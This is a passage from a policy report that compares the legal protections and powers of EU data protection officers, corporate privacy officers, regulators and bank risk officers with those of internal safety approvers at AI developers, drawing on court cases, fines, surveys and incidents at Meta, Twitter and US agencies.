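The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, explains such terms in more detail in *Role of the Data Protection Officers in EU institutions* (2025). The document applies only to those institutions, but their rules on instructions and penalties closely match the GDPR's. The EDPS counts a delayed promotion or a refused benefit as a penalty if the reason is the DPO's work, and so is a threat of one. The DPO's advice must not need anyone's approval before it goes out. A fixed-term contract can also put pressure on a DPO who suspects that renewal depends on giving advice the institution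 likes.

An employer can weaken a DPO without penalizing them, by leaving them too little time for the job. The EDPS gives the example of an official who spends 10% of a 200-day working year, or 20 days, as DPO. Two meetings of the DPO network could take eight of those days, leaving 12 for everything else. Such an officer would be like the overloaded boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, who has to accept most proposals unexamined.

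### Why the DPO has no veto

The DPO's independence depends partly on staying out of the decisions the DPO reviews. If the DPO decided that the chatbot should keep conversations for 90 days, the same person would later have to check whether that was lawful. The EDPS therefore considers that an institution cannot make its DPO responsible for the institution's compliance with the law, because that responsibility would bring authority over why and how the institution uses data, which would be a conflict of interest.

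A simple right to refuse could create the same conflict, though less obviously, because a DPO who only says no has not chosen a feature's purpose or designed it. In practice, the product team would ask what it had to change to get approval. If the DPO answered "30 days, and off by default", the DPO would have partly designed the feature and would find it harder to criticise later.

Giving the DPO a veto would also make it less clear who is responsible. The GDPR holds the controller responsible, but managers who needed the DPO's signature might treat it as proof that they had done enough.

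The law therefore protects an adviser from removal without giving them the power to refuse, while Anthropic's policy gives an approver that power without the protection. Someone who had to block a valuable product and keep the job would need both.

The DPO still has a stronger position than an ordinary adviser. A manager who rejects the DPO's advice cannot respond by replacing the DPO, as they could with a consultant, and has to keep working with someone who can speak to the chief executive, monitor what happens next and contact the regulator.

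### When the company rejects the advice

Under the 2017 guidelines, a company that rejects the DPO's advice on a DPIA should explain why in the DPIA. The DPO should also be able to present a dissenting opinion to top management and the decision-makers. The guidelines are not law, but the GDPR requires a controller to be able to show that it complies, which would be difficult without recorded reasons.

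In the chatbot example, the head of product would have to write down why memory should be on for everyone despite the DPO's advice. If a stalker later used the memory feature to find a victim, investigators could read both the warning and the reply. Managers who know this may accept a safeguard they would otherwise have refused.

The safeguard is weaker if the company does not expect an investigation. A manager can write a brief, unconvincing justification and launch the same day, because the guidelines do not require the company to wait while top management considers the dissent. The company must delay only if it acknowledges that the residual risk is high, which triggers the duty to consult the supervisory authority.

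Europol, the EU's police agency, has a better procedure for this problem. If its DPO believes the agency has broken the data protection rules, the DPO sets the executive director a deadline to fix the breach. If the director misses it, the DPO goes to the management board, and if the board also fails to resolve the matter in time, the DPO refers it to the EDPS. The procedure covers breaches of the law rather than doubtful judgements, but it gives a disagreement a next step and a timetable. Anthropic's policy has neither for a dispute between its RSO and its chief executive.

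### The EU Court on dismissal and conflicting duties

A company can evade the ban on dismissing a DPO for doing the job by giving another reason. In *Leistritz* (C-534/20), a German company dismissed its DPO, who was also its head of legal affairs, in 2018, less than six months after the appointment. The company explained that it was restructuring and would outsource its legal and data protection services. German law was stricter than the GDPR and allowed a company to dismiss such a DPO only for just cause, roughly a reason serious enough to end the contract without notice. Restructuring did not qualify.

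In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU rejected the company's argument that EU law left no room for this extra protection. It held that member states may protect DPOs more strongly than the GDPR does, even against dismissals unrelated to their work, as long as the protection does not undermine the GDPR's aims. A rule that prevented a company from removing a DPO who was unqualified or failed to do the job would undermine those aims.

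The ruling helps DPOs in Germany, but it also shows how limited the EU-wide minimum protection is. The Court explained that the GDPR protects the DPO's independence in the role and does not govern the whole employment relationship. In a country without rules like Germany's, a DPO who loses the post in a reorganisation may have to prove that the reorganisation was an excuse to remove them.

The minimum covers more than losing a job. In a University of Liechtenstein case cited by the EDPS, the court of the European Free Trade Association held in December 2025 that "dismissal" includes ending the DPO's employment contract but is not limited to it. An employer therefore cannot avoid the rule by taking away the role and keeping the person on staff.

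In *X-FAB Dresden* (C-453/21), a German company removed its DPO because he also chaired its works council, the elected body that represents employees, and the company considered the two roles incompatible. In February 2023 the Court held that a DPO may have other duties, but not ones that involve deciding the objectives and methods of using personal data. Whether a particular role does so depends on the circumstances, including the organisation's structure and internal rules.

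The Court left the decision to the German judges. That June, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled for the company because the chair of a works council helps decide which employee data the council requests and how it uses them.

The case is a useful comparison for AI developers because nobody suspected the DPO of favouring management. He represented the employees, whose data a DPO is supposed to protect, and the roles still conflicted. By the same reasoning, an RSO who also leads research has a conflict, however cautious the RSO is.

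An employer can also use the conflict rule as an excuse to remove an inconvenient DPO, by assigning the officer a conflicting task and then objecting to the conflict. The EDPS guards against this in EU institutions by treating dismissal as a last resort. The institution must show that it could not have resolved the conflict another way, such as by removing the other task.

### Fines in Berlin and Norway

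Supervisory authorities have punished companies for giving DPOs the wrong position, without having to show that anyone's data came to harm. In September 2022 Berlin's authority announced a fine of €525,000 against a subsidiary of an e-commerce group. The subsidiary's DPO was also managing director of two service companies in the group that handled customer data for it, so he was supposed to monitor decisions he had made in his other job.

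The authority had warned the company in 2021 and fined it after finding that nothing had changed. It considered the group's turnover, which ran to hundreds of millions of euros, and the fact that the company had kept the DPO in place for almost a year after the warning. The company then ended the conflict while the proceedings were still under way. A fine that is small relative to a company's turnover can evidently change how it assigns roles, although it may have less effect on a decision worth billions.

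In the Norwegian case, the DPO had too little support as well as unclear duties. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. WH Partners' *DPOs Can Wear Many Hats, But Not All* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that the authority published a fine of NOK 4 million (about €333,000) in March 2025, after an inspection that began in 2021. The company had no formal procedure for involving its DPO, so staff involved the DPO informally and case by case. The DPO lacked sufficient staff, training, information and direct access to top management.

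The Norwegian DPO also had a legal role that might have influenced how the company used data. The company had not assessed whether the two roles conflicted, and had no document that excluded the DPO from decisions about data. The company had to show that it had prevented a conflict, so the authority did not need proof that the DPO had made such decisions. Mixed roles are common. In a 2023 survey by European regulators, 17% of respondents reported that the DPO took part in decisions on using personal data.

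An AI developer could deal with its internal approver just as informally without facing a comparable penalty, unless it ignored a procedure it had promised in its published framework.

### Stronger protection in EU institutions

A separate regulation gives DPOs at EU institutions more job security than the GDPR gives DPOs at companies. Institutional DPOs serve terms of three to five years and can be reappointed. The EDPS recommends five years because a longer term makes it easier to give unwelcome advice.

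An institution can dismiss its DPO only if the officer no longer meets the conditions for the post and the EDPS agrees in advance. It needs that agreement whatever its reason for the dismissal. If the requirement covered only dismissals related to the DPO's work, the institution would decide for itself whether the requirement applied. A restructuring, the abolition of the post or a poor fit with what managers want cannot justify a dismissal, so an institution cannot rely on the reason the German company gave in *Leistritz*.

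The EDPS will still agree to a DPO's dismissal for unrelated reasons, such as serious misconduct or failure in other duties, provided that the dismissal does not undermine the DPO's independence. Decision 01/2026, adopted on January 16, 2026, sets out the steps for requesting consent. An institution that skips them may face an order or another corrective measure, and the EDPS points to its 2025 decisions about the Committee of the Regions and the European Defence Agency.

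| | DPO of a company | DPO of an EU institution | Anthropic's RSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to refuse approval | None | None | Yes, for Risk Reports and "relevant" decisions |
| Term | None required | Three to five years, renewable | None in the policy |
| Dismissal | Not for doing the job, and national law may add more protection | Only if the officer no longer meets the conditions and the EDPS consents | No protection in the policy |
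| Other duties | None that conflict | None that conflict | No restriction in the policy |

Even these DPOs cannot stop a project themselves, but they can report any concern to the EDPS without telling their institution. If a DPO fears reprisals over a complaint, the EDPS can handle the complaint directly or open an investigation on its own initiative, so that the DPO does not have to oppose the institution openly.

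### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is considering changes to the rules on DPIAs but has not yet made any. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on October 21, 2026 that it had agreed its position on the data rules. The next day, White explained in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations could begin once the European Parliament had settled its own position. In mid-November the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as plans on its page *Digitaler Omnibus*.

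The changes would mainly affect screening, the step that determines whether a use needs a DPIA. In the Council of the EU's draft of June 2026, a single European list of uses that need a DPIA would replace the national lists, and a second list, of uses that do not need one, would become compulsory. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, would draw up both lists and a common template and method, and would have to review them at least every three years.

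For the chatbot company, a common list could settle in every EU country at once whether it needed a DPIA. The list would not change who makes the final decision, since the June draft leaves Articles 36, 38 and 39 as they are. The DPO could lose some influence if the list of exempt uses were broad, because the company would have to ask for advice less often. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects to the package more broadly, arguing that some of its proposals would undermine core elements of the GDPR.

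### What an AI developer could borrow

The rule on dismissal is the most useful one to copy. Anthropic could require the consent of its Long-Term Benefit Trust before removing the RSO, and OpenAI could give its Safety and Security Committee the same role for members of the Safety Advisory Group. As in the EU institutions, the rule should cover every removal, including one the company calls a reorganisation. The trust or committee should also decide on reappointment. Otherwise, a chief executive could wait for an awkward officer's term to end.

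Anyone who stands in for the officer should have the same protection. The EDPS recommends appointing a deputy and insists that anyone who replaces the DPO have the same independence. Without this rule, a company could schedule a difficult approval for a week when the RSO is on leave and choose a more agreeable substitute.

A developer could also explain in writing why it rejected an officer's advice, and adopt Europol's series of deadlines. To make these measures effective, it should hold the launch until the last deadline has passed. An auditor could then examine whether the officer's position is independent without grading the advice itself, as the EDPS suggests for DPOs.

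The rule that keeps data protection officers (DPOs) out of decisions would not suit an internal approver, whose job is to decide. A developer would need to define conflicts of interest differently, allowing the approver to decide whether to release a model but not to build it, manage the product or be responsible for its revenue. Someone else, such as the board or an auditor, would have to review the approver's decisions, since approvers cannot monitor their own decisions the way a DPO monitors a company's.

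Complete freedom from instructions would also be harder to justify for an approver with a veto than for a DPO. A company can safely let a DPO work without instructions because it remains free to reject the DPO's advice. An approver with a veto would have to accept that the board could overrule a refusal. The approver would therefore have less independence than a DPO in forming a final decision, but much more influence over the launch.

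Consulting a regulator for 8 to 14 weeks would be slow for companies that release major models every few months. It might still be reasonable for the few models whose residual risk the approver considers high, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights. The regulator would need staff who could evaluate these models, and the executives who want to launch should not decide whether to consult it.

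Data protection law does little to address a DPO's financial interests. The EU Court is concerned with conflicts between a DPO's duties, and the EDPS distinguishes these from the personal and financial interests that separate staff rules cover. Article 38 does not mention shares, so a company could comply with it and still have a DPO who would lose a lot of money if a launch failed. An AI developer would have to write its own rule, and Anthropic already has a suitable one, which bans financial interests for outside reviewers.

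## How privacy officers and privacy reviews work in practice

Data protection officers (DPOs) have less independence in practice than the GDPR requires. In European surveys, most organisations reported following their DPO's advice, but many DPOs lacked time, took instructions or helped to make the decisions they were supposed to check. Researchers who have interviewed privacy staff disagree about how much those staff influence products. In several disputes at companies and US agencies, the people who objected left and the project went ahead. Regulators have been more successful at stopping or delaying AI products over privacy, although they often acted only after the launch.

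### What DPOs and their employers report

In 2023, 25 supervisory authorities jointly examined how organisations treat their data protection officers. They contacted about 62,000 organisations and officers and received 17,490 replies. The European Data Protection Board published the results in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). The EU's own institutions answered a similar questionnaire, and the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Results of the Survey on the designation and position* (2024) covers their 69 replies.

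| Reported situation | Joint survey | EU institutions |
|---|---|---|
| The DPO lacks sufficient resources | About 31% | 30 of 69 |
| The DPO receives instructions on how to do the job | 14% | 6 of 69 |
| The DPO takes part in decisions on using personal data | 17% | 10 of 69 |
| The DPO drafts or carries out impact assessments | 33% | 26 of 69 |
| Nobody expects the DPO to report regularly to top management | 17% | 6 of 69 |
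| The organisation has dismissed or penalised the DPO for doing the job | 0% to 4%, depending on the country | 3 of 69 |

The joint survey's percentages are averages or midpoints of the national results, so an authority with ten replies counts as much as one with 10,257. The national results also varied widely. The share of respondents who considered the DPO's resources sufficient ranged from 38% in one country to 100% in two others, and in eight countries more than 20% reported that the DPO received instructions.

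Lack of time is probably the most common problem. Fewer than half of the DPOs worked full time in the role. At the EU institutions, only 19 of 69 did, and 21 of the 69 had no staff to help them. DPOs most commonly reported to top management once or twice a year, so in many organisations they report too rarely to influence a particular launch.

The conflicts of duty are more serious than the table may suggest. When DPOs write an impact assessment themselves, nobody independent is left to give the legally required advice. About a fifth of respondents had made the DPO responsible for whether the use of data was lawful. Up to 15 of the authorities saw likely conflicts of interest or other risks to DPOs' independence.

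Only 35% of respondents said their organisation always recorded its reasons when it rejected the data protection officer's (DPO's) advice. Yet about 90% rated their organisation as good or very good at following that advice. The high ratings could mean that DPOs are persuasive, or that they avoid giving advice they expect managers to reject.

#### Who answered

Organisations sent 15,108 of the replies, and DPOs only 2,382. An organisation has an obvious reason to overstate its compliance when a regulator asks about it. Among the organisations, 61% said they followed the DPO's opinions very well, compared with 47% of the DPOs who replied. Similarly, 55% of the organisations and 40% of the DPOs said the DPO always had enough information to do the job.

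The type of inquiry also affected the answers, with respondents generally describing their compliance more favourably in formal investigations than in large anonymous surveys. In the four countries or regions where authorities questioned only private organisations, 91% of respondents considered the DPO's resources sufficient, compared with 66% where authorities questioned only public bodies. The type of inquiry may partly explain this gap, because two of the four authorities that questioned only private organisations, those in Austria and Bavaria, were conducting formal investigations of small groups.

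The authorities heard back from only about one in eight of the DPOs they contacted. The busiest may have been the least likely to fill in a questionnaire, which would make the resource problem look smaller than it is. But DPOs who want a larger budget have a reason to tell a regulator they need one.

The figures on dismissal are the least reliable, because a dismissed DPO is no longer there to answer for the organisation. The highest rate in the joint survey, 4.35%, corresponds to three cases among 69 EU institutions, where DPOs have the strongest legal protection. Three cases are too few to tell whether those DPOs felt safer reporting a reprisal or the protection failed to prevent some reprisals.

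#### A newer and harsher survey

The privacy campaign group noyb surveyed DPOs and other privacy professionals in July 2025. noyb's *Evidence-based GDPR Optimisation* (2026) reports that 82% of those who worked for controllers thought current risk assessments lead to a predefined outcome. On this view, staff decide first and write the assessment to justify the decision. Respondents also thought that impact assessments take a lot of work and provide limited protection.

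The number may be biased because noyb recruited respondents through its own newsletter and social media accounts, whose followers could be unusually critical. It received 1,190 responses and analysed the 510 that were complete enough and came from people at organisations subject to the GDPR. Respondents also estimated their workload poorly, reporting hours that added up to far more than a realistic working week. The survey asked for their opinion of risk assessments, not how many assessments had changed a product. noyb's *DPO survey* also describes an earlier survey by the group, in which 74% of in-house privacy professionals expected an inspector to find significant violations at an average company.

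As a remedy, the respondents favoured clear thresholds over open-ended judgements of risk, and 91% wanted a list of prohibited uses of data. An officer could point to such a list instead of arguing about how likely harm is, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could once point to fixed thresholds.

### Two departments with the same technology

Surveys provide little evidence about whether a well-placed officer can change a decision. In their 2008 study *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, Bamberger and Mulligan compared how two US government departments assessed the same technology under the same law.

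Since 2002, US agencies have had to write a privacy impact assessment before they develop or buy a computer system that holds information about identifiable people. The State Department planned to equip US passports with chips that can be read by radio from a distance, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) planned to put such chips in a form that foreign visitors carry across land borders.

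The State Department's seven-paragraph public assessment mentioned neither the radio technology nor any risk it might create, although officials had been discussing since January 2003 the danger that strangers could secretly read the chips. The department did not order tests of this danger until February 2005, several months after finishing the assessment. After outside criticism, it added encryption, a code to lock the chip, and shielding in the passport cover, and the launch was delayed by a year.

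DHS wrote two assessments, of eight and 33 pages, that described the system and matched each privacy threat with a safeguard. Its privacy officer also met privacy and immigration groups, whose concerns influenced later assessments and the design. The department abandoned the project in 2007 because the chips could not track who had left the country, which was their main purpose. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the scrutiny that began with the assessments contributed greatly to that decision.

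The difference went beyond this one technology. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told the Senate that most of the State Department's assessments were one or two pages long, while those at agencies such as DHS were 25 to 35 pages. The group said it had written to the Secretary of State about the problem but never received a reply (CDT, 2008).

#### What the researchers credit

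Bamberger and Mulligan give three explanations for the better work at DHS. The first is the status and independence of its chief privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly. Congress had created her post by law, and she reported directly to the head of the department, who supported her. The law required a report to Congress on privacy. Kelly interpreted this as a right to speak to Congress without the department's approval, and she mostly kept DHS and the White House from editing her office's reports. She could therefore warn colleagues that a bad decision would become public.

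The second explanation is Kelly's staff. She hired lawyers, technologists and people with government experience, and placed privacy officers inside the operating units, including the border project. These officers could raise a problem while engineers were still choosing the technology. At the State Department, the senior official responsible for privacy had many other duties, and the civil servants who handled it day to day had less authority.

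The third is an outside committee of privacy and security experts, which Kelly persuaded the department to set up. Officials had to explain their projects to committee members whose opinions they could not predict. Psychological research suggests that this makes people consider objections in advance.

But the committee cannot explain the quality of the two assessments, because both date from 2004 and DHS did not announce the committee's first members until February 2005. It could have influenced only the later stages of the project. The other two explanations fit the timing better, but a comparison of two departments cannot separate their effects from those of other differences between the departments. For example, DHS was a new organisation, so Kelly could establish her role before colleagues had settled into habits that excluded her.

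Even DHS had an uneven record. By its own figures for 2006, 76% of the systems that needed a privacy assessment lacked a complete and current one. A strong officer with a small office may be able to improve a prominent project while hundreds of others go ahead without review.

The improvement at DHS did not last either. After Kelly resigned, the post stayed empty for ten months. Her successor had less experience in privacy policy and used the office's authority less, and a new central policy office took over some of its influence. All this happened without a change in the law that created the post, so Bamberger and Mulligan recommend writing more of the officer's independence into law. They point to a 2007 bill that would have given the DHS privacy officer wider powers to investigate and required the department to notify Congress if it transferred or removed the officer.

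#### Why environmental reviews became stronger

The privacy assessments were loosely modelled on the environmental impact statements that US agencies have had to write since 1970. Many agencies resisted those statements at first too. According to Bamberger and Mulligan, agencies took the statements seriously once a White House council issued detailed rules and courts began to halt projects with inadequate ones. When Bamberger and Mulligan wrote, nobody had yet challenged a privacy impact assessment in court.

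This history suggests that a required document has more effect when an outsider can stop the project because the document is poor. An AI developer's risk report is currently more like the privacy assessment than the environmental one, because a weak report does not automatically stop anything.

### Influential officers and symbolic reviews

Bamberger and Mulligan also studied companies and were fairly optimistic about them. Research for their book *Privacy on the Ground*, first published in 2015, covered the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. In *The Modern Privacy Function*, they describe almost a hundred interviews with leading corporate privacy officers, regulators and other professionals. They found that officers had the most power in Germany and the United States, two countries with very different laws.

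The publisher's summary of Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Ground* links this result to how precise the rules were. Companies in Germany and the United States, where regulation was more ambiguous, had the strongest privacy management. Companies in France and Spain had more detailed rules and tended to concentrate on complying with them. A plausible reason is that companies need an expert to anticipate what regulators and the public will object to when the law is ambiguous, but can meet detailed requirements by having someone fill in forms.

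In *Industry Unbound* (2021), Waldman, a legal scholar and sociologist, reached a much bleaker conclusion. The book draws on nearly four years of interviews, surveys and observation at technology companies. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Waldman conducted 125 interviews and also attended product design meetings. Waldman found that companies confined privacy staff to narrow tasks that suited the business. Many of these staff sincerely believed in privacy and did not realise that their routine work was helping the company collect more data.

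Waldman (2020) argues in *Privacy Law's False Promise* that paperwork has taken the place of privacy protection. Companies hold training sessions, commission audits and keep records, and outsiders treat these as evidence that the companies obey the law. Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) reports that Waldman includes impact assessments among these substitutes and calls them "window dressing". In an interview with the law professor Daniel Solove, Waldman said that the GDPR relies heavily on procedures, which technology companies are very good at reducing to checklists.

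#### Why the two accounts differ

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the researchers interviewed different people. For the American part of their work, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom other professionals had named as leaders in the field, as they explain in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*. This is a sensible way to learn what the best officers do, but not how common such officers are. The officers may also have overestimated their own influence. Waldman interviewed engineers and more junior privacy staff, who see what happens to a policy after the chief privacy officer announces it.

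Bamberger and Mulligan asked whether privacy officers had senior positions, resources and a say in strategy, while Waldman asked whether products ended up collecting less data. Both accounts could be true of one company, because an officer can attend every important meeting and report to the chief executive while engineers build much the same product as before.

Their samples also differ in time and industry. Most of the earlier interviews took place before the GDPR applied, when companies that appointed a senior privacy officer often did so voluntarily. Waldman's research overlapped with the rush to comply with the GDPR and focused on technology companies, many of which earn their money from personal data. Officers have an easier job at a bank or a manufacturer, where protecting privacy rarely threatens the main source of income. A frontier AI developer is closer to Waldman's companies,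 because a refusal would delay the product the business depends on.

Bamberger and Mulligan think that ambiguous laws can strengthen privacy officers because the company needs their judgement, while Waldman thinks that ambiguity lets companies decide what the law means and then persuade regulators to accept their version. The outcome may depend on whether anyone outside the company is likely to challenge its interpretation. In an interview with Solove, Bamberger and Mulligan called privacy officers "linchpins" but said that their effect depends on forces outside the company.

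Waldman's evidence is more useful for judging whether a review can stop a launch, because it covers the design process as well as the officer's account of it. But neither project counted how many products in a sample changed or failed to launch after a review. An AI developer could do this with little effort by keeping each product team's first proposal and comparing it with what the company released.

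### Meta's protected compliance officers

The US government has given one group of corporate officers much of the job protection that Anthropic's policy lacks. In July 2019, Facebook (now Meta) agreed to pay $5 billion to settle Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had broken an earlier privacy order. A court approved the settlement in April 2020.

Under the resulting order, a privacy committee of independent directors approves the compliance officers who run Facebook's privacy programme. Only that committee, and not the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, can remove them. The officers and Zuckerberg must separately certify to the FTC that the company is complying, and any of them could face civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. Facebook must also review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and document its decisions.

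The threat of penalties gives the officers a strong personal reason not to sign something untrue. However, the order does not require their consent for each launch. They certify that the company has a working programme, and a company can have one and still launch a product they dislike.

The protection does not cover everyone who might object. A former head of security at Meta's WhatsApp alleged in a September 2025 lawsuit that Meta had retaliated against him for reporting security failures that he believed breached the order. Meta denied this and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

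The FTC came to think the order was too weak. In May 2023 it alleged that Meta had not fully complied, citing an independent assessor who had found gaps in the privacy programme. It proposed forbidding Meta to launch new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme had no material gaps. This would have given the outside assessor something close to a veto over all the company's launches at once. Meta contested the proposal in court.

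#### Automated reviews

NPR reported in May 2025, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and other risks. Previously, human reviewers had to approve most changes. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in the organisation that carried out the reviews.

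Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new or complex problems. This is reasonable for thousands of minor changes, and software may apply a rule more consistently than a tired reviewer. But according to NPR, the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. The decision depends on answers from the product team, which has an interest in describing its product as routine.

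The compliance officers keep their protection from dismissal throughout such a change, but they have fewer reviewers who might notice a misleading questionnaire. A rule that protects an approver's job should therefore also protect the staff and procedures that inform the approver.

### Twitter after the change of owner

Twitter was also under an FTC order when Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. The order, from May of that year, required the company to examine the privacy and security risks of new products before launching them. About two weeks after the purchase, Twitter began selling the blue tick, which had previously marked accounts whose owners it had verified.

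The chief privacy officer, the chief information security officer and the chief compliance officer all resigned around the time of the launch. In a court filing in September 2023, the US Justice Department cited testimony from former employees that the company had launched the service too quickly to follow its normal security and privacy review. According to the filing, layoffs and resignations had also left nobody responsible for about 37% of the controls in the privacy and security programme.

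Twitter's trust and safety team had also warned about the product itself, giving managers a seven-page list of risks that included impersonation, according to Platformer, a technology newsletter. Twitter launched it anyway. People used paid ticks to impersonate companies and public figures, and Twitter suspended sales within days.

The resignations did not stop the launch, but they drew the attention of the FTC, which said publicly that it was following events at Twitter "with deep concern". A resignation can warn outsiders that something is wrong, but it also removes the person best placed to object to the next product.

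A less formal refusal worked better a few weeks later. Musk told staff to give outside journalists full access to the company's systems, according to a letter the FTC's chair sent to Congress in February 2024. Security employees feared this would expose users' private information and breach the order, so they had staff look up material for the journalists instead of giving them direct access. These employees had no veto, but they controlled the systems, could cite a legal order, and offered Musk a way to get most of what he wanted.

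### Privacy officials in the US government

The comparison of the State Department and DHS suggested that a privacy officer's influence depends heavily on support from senior leaders. Events since January 2025 have shown that a government can withdraw that support quickly.

That month, President Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, leaving it with too few members to take formal decisions. In February, CNN reported that the Office of Personnel Management, which holds records on millions of federal workers, had dismissed members of its privacy team. CNN had asked the agency for records about access to its systems and received an email wishing it luck because the privacy team had just lost their jobs.

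Senior officials who opposed new uses of data also left. David Lebryk, the most senior career official at the Treasury, left in January 2025 after a dispute over giving associates of Musk, then an adviser to the president, access to the government's payment systems. The acting head of the tax authority resigned in April, after the Treasury agreed to share taxpayers' information with immigration officials. Neither was a privacy officer, and both had much more authority than most privacy officers.

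In November 2025 a federal judge halted the tax authority's policy of sharing addresses with immigration officials. The court could do this because Congress had strictly limited the use of tax records by law. By then the authority had already shared the addresses of tens of thousands of people.

These cases are an extreme test because they concern access that a new government wanted for its own staff and policies. They also involve public officials, whom a president can often remove more easily than a company can remove a protected employee. They still show that a law can require an agency to have a privacy officer without preventing its leaders from leaving the post empty, dismissing the officer's staff or having someone else make the decision.

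### When a regulator stops an AI product

Since 2023, European supervisory authorities have intervened in several prominent AI products, each time forcing a change that the company had not planned.

| Product or plan | Authority | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Italy | Four months after launch, in March 2023 | Unavailable in Italy for about four weeks |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Ireland | Before the EU launch, in June 2023 | Launch delayed by about a month |
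| Meta's use of European posts to train AI | Ireland | Before training began, in June 2024 | Delayed by about 11 months |
| X's use of European posts to train Grok | Ireland | About three months after it began, in August 2024 | X agreed to stop using the posts concerned |
| DeepSeek's chatbot | Italy | Shortly after it became popular, in January 2025 | An order to stop using Italians' data |

Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT because it doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data, and because the service did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users and then negotiated with the regulator. The service returned at the end of April 2023 with clearer privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a request for users to confirm their age. The regulator did not require OpenAI to retrain the model.

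The Bard case is the clearest example of how a regulator can give force to an internal document. Google told the Irish authority that it was about to launch the chatbot in the EU. The authority said it had received neither a detailed briefing nor a copy of the data protection impact assessment, and Google postponed the launch. A company that expects this response has a good reason to finish the assessment early, and its DPO has more bargaining power when unhappy with a draft.

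Meta notified users before it began training AI on their public posts, which gave opponents time to act. In June 2024 noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, and about a week later Meta paused the plan at the Irish authority's request. Meta began training in May 2025, a few days after a German court refused a consumer group's request for an injunction. By then it had offered users clearer notices and a simpler way to object. The authority obtained a long delay and better safeguards without issuing a formal ban.

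X gave less warning. It had been using public posts to train Grok since May 2024 under a setting that was on by default, and many users discovered this only in July. The Irish authority went to the High Court in August, using an urgent power for the first time. X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected from EU users between May 7 and August 1, and made the commitment permanent in September. The authority had restricted the data used to train Grok, but X did not have to withdraw Grok itself.

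#### What the authorities had that officers lacked

The companies could not dismiss these regulators, reassign them or reduce their bonuses. The regulators could also take a dispute to court, impose a fine or explain their objections in public. The companies' own DPOs may have had the same concerns in any of these cases, but their duty of confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to know.

But the authorities usually knew less about the product than the company's staff, and several learned about a problem from the press or from complaints. Three of the five interventions came after people had started using the product or the company had started using the data. An internal approver could have acted earlier and at much lower cost.

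The regulators' successes also depended on a specific law about personal data. None of the five cases concerned whether a model could escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon, and a data protection authority would have had little power to delay a launch for those reasons. The European Commission is better placed to support an officer who objects on safety grounds, because of its powers under the AI Act.

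A regulator's order is also easier to enforce against a company with staff and revenue in the country. DeepSeek told the Italian authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop using Italians' data anyway, but had few obvious ways to make a Chinese company comply. DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea's regulator. It suspended new downloads of its app there in February 2025 at the regulator's recommendation, and restored them about two months later with a revised privacy policy. People who had already installed the app could keep using it during the suspension.

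## Risk officers and safety approvers in banks, aviation, spaceflight and medicines

In the European Union, a drug maker may not sell a batch of medicine until a Qualified Person, often its own employee, has certified it. This is probably the strongest veto any industry gives an insider. Banks, Boeing and NASA also rely on insiders to object to dangerous decisions, but those insiders have narrower powers or depend more on the people they may have to refuse. Most of these insiders, including Qualified Persons, have an advantage over an internal approver at an AI developer because they can check a trading position, an aircraft part or a tablet against an existing standard.

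| Post | Does a refusal stop the decision? | What protects the officer | Who can overrule the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of risk at an EU bank | Only if the bank has granted a veto | The supervising directors must approve a removal | The bank's top management body |
| Head of compliance at a very large online platform | No | The management body must approve a removal | Managers can reject the advice |
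| Boeing employee acting for the US regulator | Yes, for the item under review | A legal ban on interference, but Boeing sets the pay | The regulator |
| NASA technical authority | Usually | Funding and a reporting line outside the project | Senior officials, up to the head of NASA |
| Qualified Person at a drug maker | Yes | A personal legal duty, but no special protection from dismissal in EU medicines law | Nobody in the company, though another Qualified Person could certify the batch |

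### Whether a strong risk officer makes a bank safer

Many banks have had a chief risk officer (CRO) since the 1990s, so researchers can compare dozens of banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 US bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

Ellul and Yerramilli scored the strength of each company's risk management for every year from 1994 to 2009. Four of the score's six components concern the chief risk officer (CRO): whether the company had one, whether the CRO was an executive officer, whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's. A company also scored higher if an independent member of the board committee overseeing risk had worked in finance, and if that committee met more often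 than average.

The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. When a company's score was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the following year was between 5.4% and 13.2% lower, depending on the statistical method. For a company with average tail risk, that means a fall of 4.1% to 4.4% on those days instead of 4.7%, a useful but not dramatic improvement.

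Companies with high scores in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans and higher profits during the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 11% lower tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on the size of these crisis effects, because a simple comparison misses many differences between companies. The link between high scores and smaller holdings of risky mortgage securities shrank and lost statistical significance once the researchers accounted for the very large holdings of the biggest banks.

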